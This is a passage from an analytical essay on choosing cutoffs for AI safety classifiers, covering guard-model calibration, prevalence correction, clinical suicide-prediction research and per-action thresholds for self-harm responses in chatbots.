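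The 2012 dual-processing paper goes further and suggests that intuition can correct the ordinary threshold. Because most approved treatments have benefits much larger than their harms, their calculated thresholds are very low, and doctors who followed them strictly would cause a large increase in wasteful care. This seems to be a reason to improve the calculation. If waste is bad, it should be counted in H, where other people can check the figure. A doctor's reluctance to treat might make up for the omission by chance, but it could just as easily be ten times too strong.

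The main objection to regret-based thresholds is that they describe decision-makers, including whatever they have reason to fear. Doctors who treat fewer patients because the last one bled have learned very little about the next one. In a company, the people who set the cutoff face lawsuits over missed cases, and their expected regret will reflect that. Users who are blocked needlessly have no say in how regret is rated. Blame could be a useful guide if courts and the public held companies responsible for both kinds of error in proportion to the harm, but the cases against OpenAI described here all concern harm that it failed to prevent.

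Another problem with using case-by-case regret to set a cutoff is that a cutoff is a policy for a very large number of cases. If the earlier group, with a 5% chance of being true cases, contained 100,000 cases, acting on them all would gain about 45,000 units and lose about 95,000. Luck hardly affects totals over so many cases, so leaving the group alone is almost certain to be the better policy in hindsight, and a company that judges its policy as a whole has nothing to regret. It feels regret only when it looks at the 5,000 missed cases one at a time, as a jury or a reporter would.

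Regret is still useful for checking a calculation. If the calculated threshold for a self-harm detector is 10% and the staff would be horrified to use anything above 2%, they should try to find out why. They may realize that B omits the grief of the user's family, which is a real loss, and raise B. If they find only that the company would look bad in court, B should stay as it is.

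## Is a classifier's score a probability?

A treatment threshold is a probability, so a company can compare a classifier's score with it only if the score is also a probability. Many safety classifiers output a number between 0 and 1, but that number may not be a probability. Like a doctor's estimates, the scores must be calibrated. For example, about 10% of the conversations that score 0.1 must be true cases. A classifier can rank conversations accurately without being calibrated. Halving every score would leave the order of conversations and the AUC unchanged, but the old and new scores couldn't both be calibrated.

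A score used to decide on a single action needs to be accurate as a probability only at that action's threshold. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves that a score is calibrated at the treatment threshold if and only if no rescaling would increase its net benefit. Suppose an action has a threshold of 2%, and 2% of the conversations that score 0.02 are true cases. A cutoff of 0.02 is then best for that action, even if only half the conversations that score 0.9 are true cases.

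### When miscalibration is worse than no model

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, simulated patients whose true risks they knew, distorted those risks in several ways and recalculated net benefit. Miscalibration lowered net benefit, sometimes below that of using no model. A model that overestimated risk could do worse than treating no one when the threshold was above the prevalence, and one that underestimated risk could do worse than treating everyone when the threshold was below it.

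The rule about predictive values explains both results. Overestimated scores bring people whose real risk is below the threshold into the flagged group, and with enough of them the group as a whole is no longer worth treating. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, writes net benefit in a form that makes this visible:

net benefit = share flagged × (positive predictive value − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

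If a model flags 5% of patients at a threshold of 20%, and 30% of the flagged patients are ill, its net benefit is 0.006. If its scores are too high and only 12% of the flagged patients are ill, its net benefit is −0.005.

The real example in Van Calster and Vickers is a model that predicts whether the lymph nodes remaining after chemotherapy for testicular cancer contain only benign tissue, in which case removing them does no good. The researchers built it on 150 patients in Norway, 52% of whom had benign tissue, and tested it on 315 in Indiana, where the figure was 27%. In Indiana its scores were too extreme at both ends. At thresholds up to 15%, it did worse than assuming all the men had benign tissue, and from 65% to 90% it did worse than assuming none did. Recalibrating the scores removed both problems.

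If a condition affects 1 conversation in 10,000, the threshold for nearly any action that isn't suitable for every user is above the prevalence. AI safety classifiers therefore mostly face the danger of scores that are too high, which could make using a classifier worse than having none.

### How well calibrated are guard models?

Most public evidence concerns guard models, which are language models that developers train to label a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. A language model computes a number for each word it might write next. Researchers take the numbers for "safe" and "unsafe", z(safe) and z(unsafe), and convert them into a score:

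score = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

The result always lies between 0 and 1, but nothing in the formula makes it match how often the content is actually unsafe.

The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, the probability the model assigns to its chosen label. In each bin they take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct labels, then average the gaps, weighted by bin size. A bin with an average confidence of 95% and 80% correct labels has a gap of 15 percentage points.

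*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. The models were three generations of Meta's Llama Guard, two versions of Aegis Guard, WildGuard, MD-Judge and two classifiers from the HarmBench project. Average expected calibration error ranged from 14.4 percentage points (WildGuard) to 28.5 (the first Llama Guard) on prompts, and from 11.4 to 28.0 on responses. Several models made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence.

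Calibration was worse on adversarial prompts, which are written to get around safety training. On these prompts, WildGuard scored 92.8% on F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, but its ECE was 34.9 points. Calibration also depended on which AI had written the text. One HarmBench classifier had an ECE of 3 points on responses from Qwen and 30 points on responses from Solar.

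Those guards are now old. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared newer ones with their own model, LLaDA-Guard, on seven datasets. One of these contains only harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito:

| Guard model | Average ECE (points) | ECE on the harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8 | 15.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5 | 7.5 |
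| WildGuard 7B | 10.9 | 23.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9 | 13.4 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6 | 30.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8 | 23.5 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8 | 65.4 |

The newer Llama Guard 4 is less well calibrated than Llama Guard 3. Its average error is higher, and it does about three and a half times as badly on a measure that penalizes confident mistakes most heavily.

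Calibration is worse on unfamiliar kinds of input. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on logs of AI agents' actions and on rules that customers write. Every public guard had an ECE above 30 points on at least one of the three test sets. PolicyGuard, a guard trained to detect violations of written policies, had an ECE of 8 points on one set of policies and 45 on the agent logs.

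These figures also depend on how researchers run the model. For the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's moderation dataset, Pham and colleagues report an ECE of 4.5 points, while Lek and colleagues report 28.8. Lek's group used the model's strict mode, which counts borderline content as unsafe, and this may explain part of the gap. Neither group measured the classifiers that OpenAI and Anthropic run on their own traffic.

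Some training methods improve calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training Llama Guard models to be robust to changes in wording cut their ECE by 35% to 40%, though Llama Guard 3 was still off by 23 to 29 points on one dataset.

A low ECE is weak evidence that a cutoff is sound. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking, 12.7 points, but missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 3 points on harmful items and 73 on harmless ones, because it confidently flagged most items of both kinds. When harmful conversations are rare, ECE is misleading in the same way as accuracy, because a classifier that scores every conversation 0 is useless but has almost no error.

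### Correcting for prevalence

A calibrated score can become badly wrong when prevalence changes. Developers usually train and test guards on data with far more harmful content than real traffic contains. Half of Lek and colleagues' training examples were unsafe, and their formula for turning the model's output into a probability assumes that safe and unsafe content are equally common. They note that the real ratio is often unknown.

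A calibrated score's odds are the prior odds (the odds at the prevalence) multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence in the conversation. If only the prevalence has changed, the likelihood ratio stays the same, so it is enough to exchange one set of prior odds for the other:

corrected odds = score odds × (deployment prior odds / training prior odds)

Take a score of 0.9 from a classifier trained on balanced data, and suppose that 0.1% of real conversations are harmful. The score odds are 9, the training prior odds are 1 and the deployment prior odds are 1/999. The corrected odds are 9/999, which is a probability of about 0.9%. This is what several scores from balanced data mean at lower prevalences:

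| Score on balanced data | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 0.1% | Prevalence 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% | 9.1% |

The useful cutoffs are all close to 1. At a prevalence of 0.01%, an action with a threshold of 1% needs a cutoff of 0.990, and one with a threshold of 10% needs 0.9991. A company that rounds scores to two decimal places can't distinguish the second cutoff from a score of 1.

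Medical researchers face the same problem when they add copies of rare cases to their training data. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* did this to predict large coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. Before correction, the number of observed cases was only 5.4% of the number the model predicted. Shifting every score's log odds by one constant, the same kind of correction as above, brought the ratio of observed to predicted cases to 1.00. However, the 95% confidence interval was 0.50 to 2.00, and the model still overestimated the highest risks.

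The company also needs to know the prevalence in its own traffic. When probabilities are small, an estimate that is twice the true prevalence roughly doubles the corrected probability.

The correction fails when the cases themselves differ, not just their frequency. It assumes that true cases get the same spread of scores in deployment as in training, and that harmless conversations do too. Attackers who disguise their requests break the first assumption. Ordinary users break the second if developers trained the classifier on unusually suspicious harmless prompts. A new input format, like the agent logs, can break both. A change in the AUC is a warning sign, because a change in prevalence alone wouldn't cause it. In the testicular cancer example, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, so correcting for the lower share of benign tissue in Indiana wouldn't have been enough.

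It also fails if the original score was wrong. Hu found that Llama-3.1-8B was so overconfident that its log odds had to be divided by 9. A raw score of 0.9 from that model corresponds to a probability of about 56% on balanced data and about 0.13% at a prevalence of 0.1%, a seventh of the figure above.

### Recalibration and the shortage of cases

With labeled examples from deployment, a company can fit the correction instead of deriving it. Logistic recalibration estimates two numbers, a and b:

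log odds of a true case = a + b × log odds of the score

A nonzero a moves all the scores up or down, as the prevalence correction does. If b is below 1, it pulls extreme scores toward the middle. Temperature scaling, the most common method for language models, keeps a at zero and estimates only b, written as 1/T, where T is the "temperature". It can correct overconfidence, but it can't adjust a classifier trained on balanced data for a setting where positive cases are rare, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature.

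Isotonic regression drops the assumption that one formula fits all scores. It sorts the examples by score and fits a step function that never decreases. Suppose three groups of 100 conversations, in order of rising score, contain one, four and two true cases. The third group has fewer true cases than the second despite its higher scores, so the method merges the two and gives both a probability of 3%. Isotonic regression can fit a calibration curve of almost any rising shape, but each step needs enough cases of its own.

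Recalibration works best on data that resemble the examples used to fit it. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and tested it on the other half, which cut the ECE to between a sixth and about a third of its original value. When Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures on one dataset and applied them to others, the first Llama Guard's average error on prompts fell only from 28.5 to 26.3 points, and MD-Judge's error on responses rose from 11.4 to 14.5. On the unfamiliar formats that Pham and colleagues tested, temperature scaling reduced their model's average error from about 30 points to 18. They got it down to about 8 by training the model on several versions of each case and penalizing overconfidence more than underconfidence.

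Rare events leave few cases for fitting a model. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* (Coley, Liao and colleagues, 2023) used records of 9.6 million mental health visits, only 2,318 of which were followed by a suicide within 90 days. Some of those visits were by the same person, so there were fewer than 2,318 deaths. A common rule of thumb is that checking a calibration curve requires at least 200 cases and 200 non-cases. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, finding 200 cases would mean reading about two million randomly chosen conversations.

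Labeling only conversations that score close to the proposed cutoff takes much less work. If reviewers read 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and find 12 true cases, the probability that a conversation near the cutoff is a true case is about 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 2.1%. This interval is narrow enough to rule out a threshold of 10%, but not to choose between 1% and 2%. The method also requires very accurate reviewers. If they wrongly label 1% of harmless conversations as true cases, ten of the 12 could be mistakes.

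### A probability of what?

Even a perfectly calibrated score is only the probability of whatever the classifier's developers labeled as positive. Hu combines seven datasets into one test of whether to flag an item, but a positive label means different things across the datasets. In one, it means that a prompt is harmful. In another, it means that a prompt and response together fall under at least one of 14 types of harm, and in a third, that people rated a statement about a social group at least 4 out of 5 for toxicity. A classifier's policy can also be narrower than the one a company wants to enforce. ShieldGemma's policy covers four types of harm, and the model missed about half of the harmful items in Hu's test.

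A score may not measure what its name suggests. Lek and colleagues attached the same safe responses first to safe prompts and then to unsafe ones, and asked each guard to judge only the response. The share of responses that Qwen3Guard labeled unsafe was 42 percentage points higher with the unsafe prompts, so its "response" score partly reflected the prompt. *ProbGuard* (2026) instead scores text the model hasn't written yet, using the first few words of an answer to estimate the risk from the ways the model might continue.

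A misuse detector's score could be the probability that the content is forbidden, that the user intends harm, or that harm will follow. Each of these events needs its own B and H. Suppose blocking someone who intends harm gains 100 units and blocking anyone else loses 1. If the score is the probability of harmful intent, B is 100, H is 1 and the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%.

Suppose the score is a probability of forbidden content, and 5% of the people who ask for such content intend harm. Blocking a forbidden request then gains 100 units 5% of the time and loses 1 unit otherwise, so B is 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 1, or 4.05. The threshold is 1/5.05, or about 20%. If everyone who intends harm asks for forbidden content, this threshold leads to the same decisions as the 1% threshold for harmful intent, since a 20% chance of forbidden content is a 1% chance of harmful intent. But a company that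 applied the 1% intent threshold to a content score would block far too much.

The most useful label is often the hardest to collect. Reviewers can judge from the text whether content breaks a written policy, but they usually have to guess at intent, and the company may never learn of later harm. Coley and colleagues could use death by suicide as their label because they had state mortality records. A chatbot company without such records can calibrate a score for suicidal language. To use a threshold set for the risk of a suicide attempt, it would also need outside evidence on how often such language precedes an attempt.

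### Setting a cutoff from ranks alone

A company that doesn't trust its scores as probabilities can still rank cases by score and set a cutoff from the ranking, which doesn't require calibration. The health systems that work with Coley and colleagues consider cutoffs at percentiles of the risk score, such as the top 1% or 5% of visits, and weigh accuracy against how many patients their staff can help. Misuse teams often cap the share of harmless traffic they flag.

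Ranking also tends to remain accurate under conditions that make calibration poor. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests models that estimate whether a guard's verdict is right. On unfamiliar datasets, even the best model's estimates were off by 20.6 points on average, but all the models were good at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones. Such rankings can be used to choose which items humans review. Hu shows that sending reviewers the half of the items about which Gemma-2-9B was least confident would cut the error rate on the rest from 17.3% to 8.4%.

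But a cutoff set this way no longer reflects a judgment about benefit and harm. A cutoff at the top 1% flags the same number of conversations whether the action is a banner or a ban. If true cases become twice as common, it still flags 1%, though the conversations just below the cutoff are about twice as likely to be true cases. As with the Youden index, the company has chosen a value for B/H without meaning to. If 1 in 500 conversations at the cutoff is a true case, the implied threshold is 0.2%, so the company is acting as if the benefit of one correct flag equaled the harm of 499 false alarms.

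Ranking conversations also requires scores that differ. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. When false positives were limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its sensitivity, because no cutoff can separate conversations with the same score. Na's own guard gives its verdict without written reasoning and produces a smoother range of scores. Its ECE was 4.3 points, or 1.5 after temperature scaling.

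## What cutoffs follow for detecting self-harm risk?

The closest clinical precedent for a self-harm detector is the long effort to predict which patients will die by suicide. In a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny, 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were false alarms, and more than half of the suicides were among patients classed as low-risk. In *Pokorny's complaint*, Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) write that every later prospective study has had similar results. They want mental health services to stop relying on risk scores and give every patient an adequate standard of care.

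### The dispute over suicide prediction

Machine learning hasn't ended the argument. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. These are their pooled results for cohort studies, which follow a whole group of people and so give a more realistic prevalence than studies that select cases and non-cases separately:

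| Outcome | Sensitivity | Specificity | Prevalence | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 45% | 95% | 0.7% | 6% |
| Self-harm treated in hospital | 46% | 95% | 2.1% | 17% |
| Either | 46% | 93% | 1.6% | 9% |

The models missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves, and Spittal and colleagues found them no better than the questionnaires they were meant to replace. They conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, similarly tells staff in its self-harm guideline not to use risk tools to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. Staff should assess what each person needs instead.

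The low sensitivity is partly due to the choice of cutoff. When a study reported several cutoffs, Spittal and colleagues used the one that flags the top 5% of scores, and a lower cutoff would have found more cases. Their negative predictive value of 96% for self-harm in cohort studies looks wrong, because at a prevalence of 2.1% even random flagging would give 97.9%. The pooled sensitivity and specificity imply 98.8%.

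Ross, Zuromski and colleagues take the other side of the dispute in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (2021), which examines how accurate a model must be to justify acting on it. They simulated American primary care patients. Each flagged patient got a short $76 evaluation and then an offer of one of two treatments. A safety plan with follow-up phone calls costs $96 a year and prevents 17% of suicide attempts. Cognitive behavioral therapy, a course of talking therapy, costs $1,088 and prevents 53%.

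A program counted as worthwhile if it cost no more than $150,000 per year of healthy life gained. To meet that standard at a specificity of 95%, risk prediction needed a sensitivity of 17% for the calls and 36% for the therapy. The corresponding positive predictive values for a suicide attempt were 0.8% and 1.7%. By the predictive-value rule, these predictive values are treatment thresholds, and they imply that B is about 125 times H for the calls and just under 60 times H for the therapy.

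The simulation results match the clinical theory. When Ross and colleagues doubled the population's risk of suicide, the required sensitivity for the calls fell from 17% to 8%, but the required predictive value hardly changed. When they halved the effect of the calls, the required predictive value doubled to 1.6%, as the earlier formula H / RRR predicts.

A threshold of 0.8% is more reasonable than it sounds. Of 740 people flagged at that level of risk, about six would attempt suicide within a year without intervention. Calling all 740 would prevent one of those attempts, at a total cost of about $130,000. Ross and colleagues point out that American guidelines recommend blood thinners for some heart patients once their annual risk of a stroke is between 0.6% and 2%.

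Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, defend prediction on similar grounds. They argue that whether a predictive value is too low depends on what the flag will trigger, and that critics ignore calibration and net benefit. They have a stake in this, since Fazel led the development of OxSATS, a calculator for suicide risk after self-harm. They concede that no trial had yet tested whether using a suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes.

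### Why both sides can be right

Suppose that a predictor has the pooled accuracy for self-harm, 46% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and that a health service uses it to decide who gets follow-up calls. These are the risks it would find in two groups of patients:

| Patients | Risk within a year | Risk if flagged | Risk if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated in hospital for self-harm | 16% | 64% | 9.8% |
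| In ordinary primary care | about 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

With a threshold of 0.8%, the predictor is useless in the hospital group. Even the patients it doesn't flag have a risk far above the threshold, so the hospital should offer the calls to everyone, much as Spittal and colleagues and NICE recommend. The 16% counts all repeated self-harm, which is broader than suicide attempts, but the gap is too big for that to matter. A low score in this group could do harm if staff took it as a reason to send someone home.

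In primary care, the same predictor separates patients above the threshold from those below it. Calling every patient would be a poor use of money, but the calls are worthwhile for patients above the threshold if they work as well in that group as Ross and colleagues assume.

That is a big assumption, because the evidence for the calls comes mostly from people who had come to an emergency department, often after a suicide attempt, and a predictor is least useful for that group. Ross and colleagues found no evidence on outpatients picked out by a model, and they recommend pilot programs instead of a large-scale launch.

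The two sides also have different treatments in mind. Spittal and colleagues worry about expensive or intrusive ones such as psychiatric admission. At a positive predictive value of 6%, a treatment makes sense only if B is at least 16 times H, and it isn't obvious that admission meets that test. Spittal and colleagues object to the cost-effectiveness argument because most people who later harm themselves would score below the cutoff and get no treatment. This is a good reason to lower the cutoff, or to treat everyone where that is affordable, but not a reason to prefer treating no one.

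Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide*, predicted self-harm over the next 30 days among about 28,000 Australians with a history of treatment for opioid dependence, of whom around 46 a month harmed themselves or died by suicide. A very low threshold of 0.15% flagged 5,167 people and caught 69% of the cases, so about 0.6% of the flags were right. Only about 450 of the people flagged each month were new, so the workload is smaller than it looks. A chatbot company would also see the same users repeatedly, and could review each person once instead of starting afresh with every message.

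The 0.15% threshold is almost exactly the prevalence in that group, and it implies that finding one case is worth about 670 needless screenings. Jones and colleagues describe the decision curve as a way to find the best threshold, which is the misreading discussed earlier, because someone still has to decide whether 670 is the right number.

### Present talk and future acts

A chatbot's detector usually has an easier task than these clinical models. It checks what a person has just written for signs of suicidal thoughts, while a clinical model estimates what a person will do over months or years, often from hospital records. Spittal and colleagues excluded studies that only predicted suicidal thoughts, so their results provide little evidence about how well a detector can recognize such thoughts.

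A reader can also check a detector's flag by reading the conversation, without waiting a year to see what happens. Some responses are right whatever the future risk. For example, a person who writes that they want to die should get a careful answer now, even if they are unlikely to attempt suicide.

NICE's advice would still apply in spirit to a company that used a low score to withhold help, for example by hiding helpline numbers from users it had rated safe. It isn't a reason to avoid showing those numbers to someone who has just mentioned suicide.

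A company has to convert a clinical threshold for suicide attempts before using it in a classifier that detects suicidal talk. If a tenth of users who express suicidal thoughts would attempt suicide within a year, and hardly any other users would, then Ross and colleagues' threshold of a 0.8% risk of an attempt becomes an 8% probability that a user is expressing suicidal thoughts. The tenth is made up, and a company would need real follow-up data to replace it.

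### How common are these conversations?

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages, or 1 in 2,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The percentage of users is higher, even though its definition is stricter, because each person sends many messages in a week. For a classifier that scores single messages, the relevant prevalence is 0.05%.

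OpenAI warned that both figures might change a lot as its definitions and methods improved, but they are still the standard reference. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) used the same 2025 data to estimate that more than a million users a week discuss suicide and self-harm.

At 1 in 2,000, a detector's usefulness depends almost entirely on its specificity. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, compared a crisis filter from the health company Verily with general-purpose filters from OpenAI and NVIDIA. They used 1,800 simulated messages of their own and 794 from a public NVIDIA dataset, half of them crises in each case. The last column shows what the results would mean at OpenAI's prevalence:

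| Filter | Test messages | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags right at 0.05% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | Verily | 99.0% | 99.2% | 5.8% |
| Verily | NVIDIA | 98.2% | 85.9% | 0.35% |
| OpenAI | Verily | 41.9% | 99.9% | 17% |
| OpenAI | NVIDIA | 88.2% | 89.9% | 0.43% |
| NVIDIA | Verily | 75.9% | 75.6% | 0.16% |
| NVIDIA | NVIDIA | 90.7% | 88.6% | 0.40% |

The Verily filter looks about 17 times better on Verily's own set of messages than on the other set. The lower figure may be nearer the truth, because the harmless messages in Verily's set were about things like appointments, insurance and lab results, and none came from novelists or people making dark jokes. Most of the crisis messages in that set were also explicit. Eight of the nine researchers work for Verily.

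OpenAI's 17% is based on a single false alarm among 900 harmless messages. The confidence interval for specificity goes as low as 99.4%, which would reduce the 17% to about 3%. The low sensitivity of OpenAI's filter is less serious than it looks, because the messages Verily counted as crises included neglect, psychosis and other problems the filter wasn't built to find.

Nelson and colleagues conclude that even the best filters will raise too many false alarms to run without human oversight. This is true when the filter triggers some actions, but it can show a helpline message without oversight.

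### The Ash audit

The best evidence from real conversations is the audit of the chatbot Ash in *Beyond Simulations*. An AI judge checked each of the 20,000 sessions four times. This judge was separate from the live classifier that triggers Ash's crisis banner, and clinicians reviewed the sessions that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not.

The researchers changed the judge's cutoff partway through. In September 2025 one flag in four runs was enough to send a session to the clinicians. This produced more false positives than the clinicians could keep up with, so for the December sessions the researchers required three flags out of four:

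| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Flags required | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Sessions flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also flagged by the live classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as suicidal thoughts or self-injury | 45 (16%) | 35 (51%) |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

If the two months are comparable, the looser cutoff required 208 extra reviews and found 10 extra true cases, or about 5%. This rate, which is much lower than either month's average, is the one to weigh against the effort of a review. Dropping those reviews made sense if finding a true case was worth less than about 20 needless reviews. But the audit's main purpose was to find users who had received no help, and the stricter cutoff lost none of these cases, because all three September failures were in sessions with at least three flags.

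Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen sessions without knowing what the judge had decided. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury. At the December cutoff, the judge flagged all six and five others. Its positive predictive value was 6/11, or 55%, and no unflagged session was a true case. By the predictive-value rule, acting on these flags beats both defaults for any action with a threshold below about 55%.

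However, six cases are too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity reliably, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. At 54%, with the same prevalence and specificity, about 0.5% of unflagged sessions and only 39% of flagged sessions would be true cases. For an action with a threshold below 0.5%, acting in every session would then be better than following the judge. A helpline message could easily have a threshold that low, so Ash's maker can't determine from this sample whether to show the message to flagged users or to everyone.

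These results also measure the accuracy of the judge, not of the live classifier that protects users. The live classifier caught at most 85% of the true cases that the judge found, even if all 456 sessions that both systems flagged were true cases. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the sample includes only users who agreed to share their data. Around 1% of the sampled sessions were true cases, which is plausible for a mental health app but much too high for a general chatbot. If the prevalence were 0.05% and the judge were just as accurate, only about 6% of its flags would be correct.

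### A threshold for each action

A company needs to know both whether a user is at risk of self-harm and how serious the risk is. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, had a psychiatrist sort 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide into four levels, each with its own clinical response. A passing mention of suicide calls only for making resources available. Passive thoughts of death call for a conversation and a safety plan, signs of planning call for prompt evaluation, and an attempt or immediate danger is an emergency.

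OpenAI's moderation service separated the two upper levels from the two lower ones well, with an F1 score of 0.86. When separating all four levels, it scored 0.40 and put too many posts in the most severe one. A general-purpose language model given the psychiatrist's definitions scored 0.56, but this comparison favors the language model because the same psychiatrist also labeled the posts. Even so, a cutoff on a score like OpenAI's seems a poor way to pick out emergencies, because a high score may mean that the post is certainly about suicide, not that the person is in immediate danger.

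Krishnan and colleagues note that a California law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbot operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts and to refer users who express them to crisis services.

The table gives each action its own definition of a true case and its own threshold. The ratios of B to H are illustrative guesses, and nobody has measured them. The last column applies the earlier rule for raw-score cutoffs, using a prevalence of 1 in 2,000.

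| Action | True case | B/H (illustrative) | Treatment threshold | Likelihood ratio at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline message | Someone who could use a helpline | 999 | 0.1% | 2 |
| Switch to a safer model | A user with suicidal thoughts | 199 | 0.5% | 10 |
| Human review | A user whose trusted contact should know | Depends on the notice | 1.2% | 25 |
| Notice to a trusted contact | The same | 9 | 10% | 222 |
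| Emergency call | A user in immediate danger | 3 | 25% | 666 |

The ratios get smaller further down the table mainly because H rises. An unneeded banner or model switch is a minor nuisance. A mistaken notice to a friend reveals something private and may embarrass or frighten both people. An emergency call can send police to the home of someone who was writing a story. Serious and immediate dangers are also rarer than 1 message in 2,000, so the likelihood ratios in the last three rows are minimums.

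With these thresholds, if 5.8% of the Verily filter's flags were right, they would justify a helpline message, a safer model and a human review. If 0.35% were right, they would justify only the helpline message. Neither rate would justify contacting anyone outside the company without a further check.

The threshold for showing a helpline message is so low that a company should also consider showing it to everybody. Showing it under every chat message would be too much, because the per-message rate of 0.05% is below the 0.1% threshold. Showing it to each user once a week would meet the threshold, because 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of planning or intent. But a helpline message is less useful on a random day than when the person is in distress, and people soon stop noticing a banner they see every week.

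### Human review as a test

OpenAI's reviewers examine a case before the company notifies a trusted contact. In clinical terms, the review is a test and the notification is the treatment, so the formulas for the testing and test-treatment thresholds apply.

Take the table's ratio for the notice, with B at 9 and H at 1. Suppose that reviewers recognize 90% of the cases that warrant a notice and dismiss 95% of those that don't. Let the review itself do 0.05 units of harm, a twentieth of the harm of a mistaken notice, to cover staff time and the loss of privacy. The thresholds are:

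testing threshold = (0.05 × 1 + 0.05) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × 9) = 1.2%

test-treatment threshold = (0.95 × 1 − 0.05) / (0.95 × 1 + 0.1 × 9) = 49%

The company should do nothing below 1.2%, send the case to reviewers between 1.2% and 49%, and notify the contact immediately above 49%. Without reviewers, it would have to automatically notify the contacts of everyone above 10%.

If any sign of suicidal thoughts is grounds for a notice, a million messages at a prevalence of 0.05% would include 500 true cases. A detector with the Verily filter's better results would flag 495 of them and about 8,000 other messages, so 5.8% of the flags would be right. The reviewers would approve 446 of the true cases and 400 of the false alarms, so just over half of the notices would be right. OpenAI's actual standard is a serious safety concern, which is much rarer, so a larger share of the notices would be mistakes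 unless the detector and the reviewers were also more accurate.

The calculation assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently of the detector, but they may not, because both read the same text and convincing fiction can fool either. There would also be about 8,500 reviews per million messages, far too many for the small team that OpenAI describes, unless few users have named a contact. As with Ash, the number of reviewers may determine the cutoff.

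OpenAI sends every case to reviewers, however obvious it looks, although by this calculation it should skip the review when the probability of real danger is above 49%. Its policy is easier to defend if reviewers hardly ever dismiss a real danger. If their sensitivity is 99% instead of 90%, the test-treatment threshold rises from 49% to 87%.

Delay in review, by contrast, lowers the test-treatment threshold, because waiting harms only the people who are really in danger. If they lose a tenth of the benefit by waiting, a review that recognizes 90% of cases is only as useful as an instant one that recognizes 81%, and the threshold falls from 49% to 34%.

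Before the review starts, ChatGPT warns the user that their contact may be notified and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A user flagged by mistake therefore gets an alarming message even if a reviewer dismisses the case minutes later, and this counts as part of the test's harm. For a user in real distress, the same message might be the most useful part of the process, since it could lead them to reach out to the contact themselves.

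Consent lowers H. Both the user and the contact have to agree to the arrangement, and either can end it. This fits NICE's advice that staff should seek consent to share information as early as possible and tell the person if they have to break confidentiality. Alerts to parents, triggered by signs of acute distress, differ because the teenager may not have chosen that parent as a confidant. Many teenagers probably benefit more than an adult would, because a parent can do more. But an alert could make things much worse for a teenager whose distress is about the parent. A single threshold for all linked accounts treats these families alike, so a reviewer who can see what the distress is about could make better decisions.

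### What is known about the actions

B is the gain over what would have happened anyway. In the Ash audit, the chatbot had already offered crisis resources in nearly all the sessions that the classifier missed, so a banner would have added little. The better a chatbot handles distress by itself, the less a separate helpline message adds and the higher its threshold should be.

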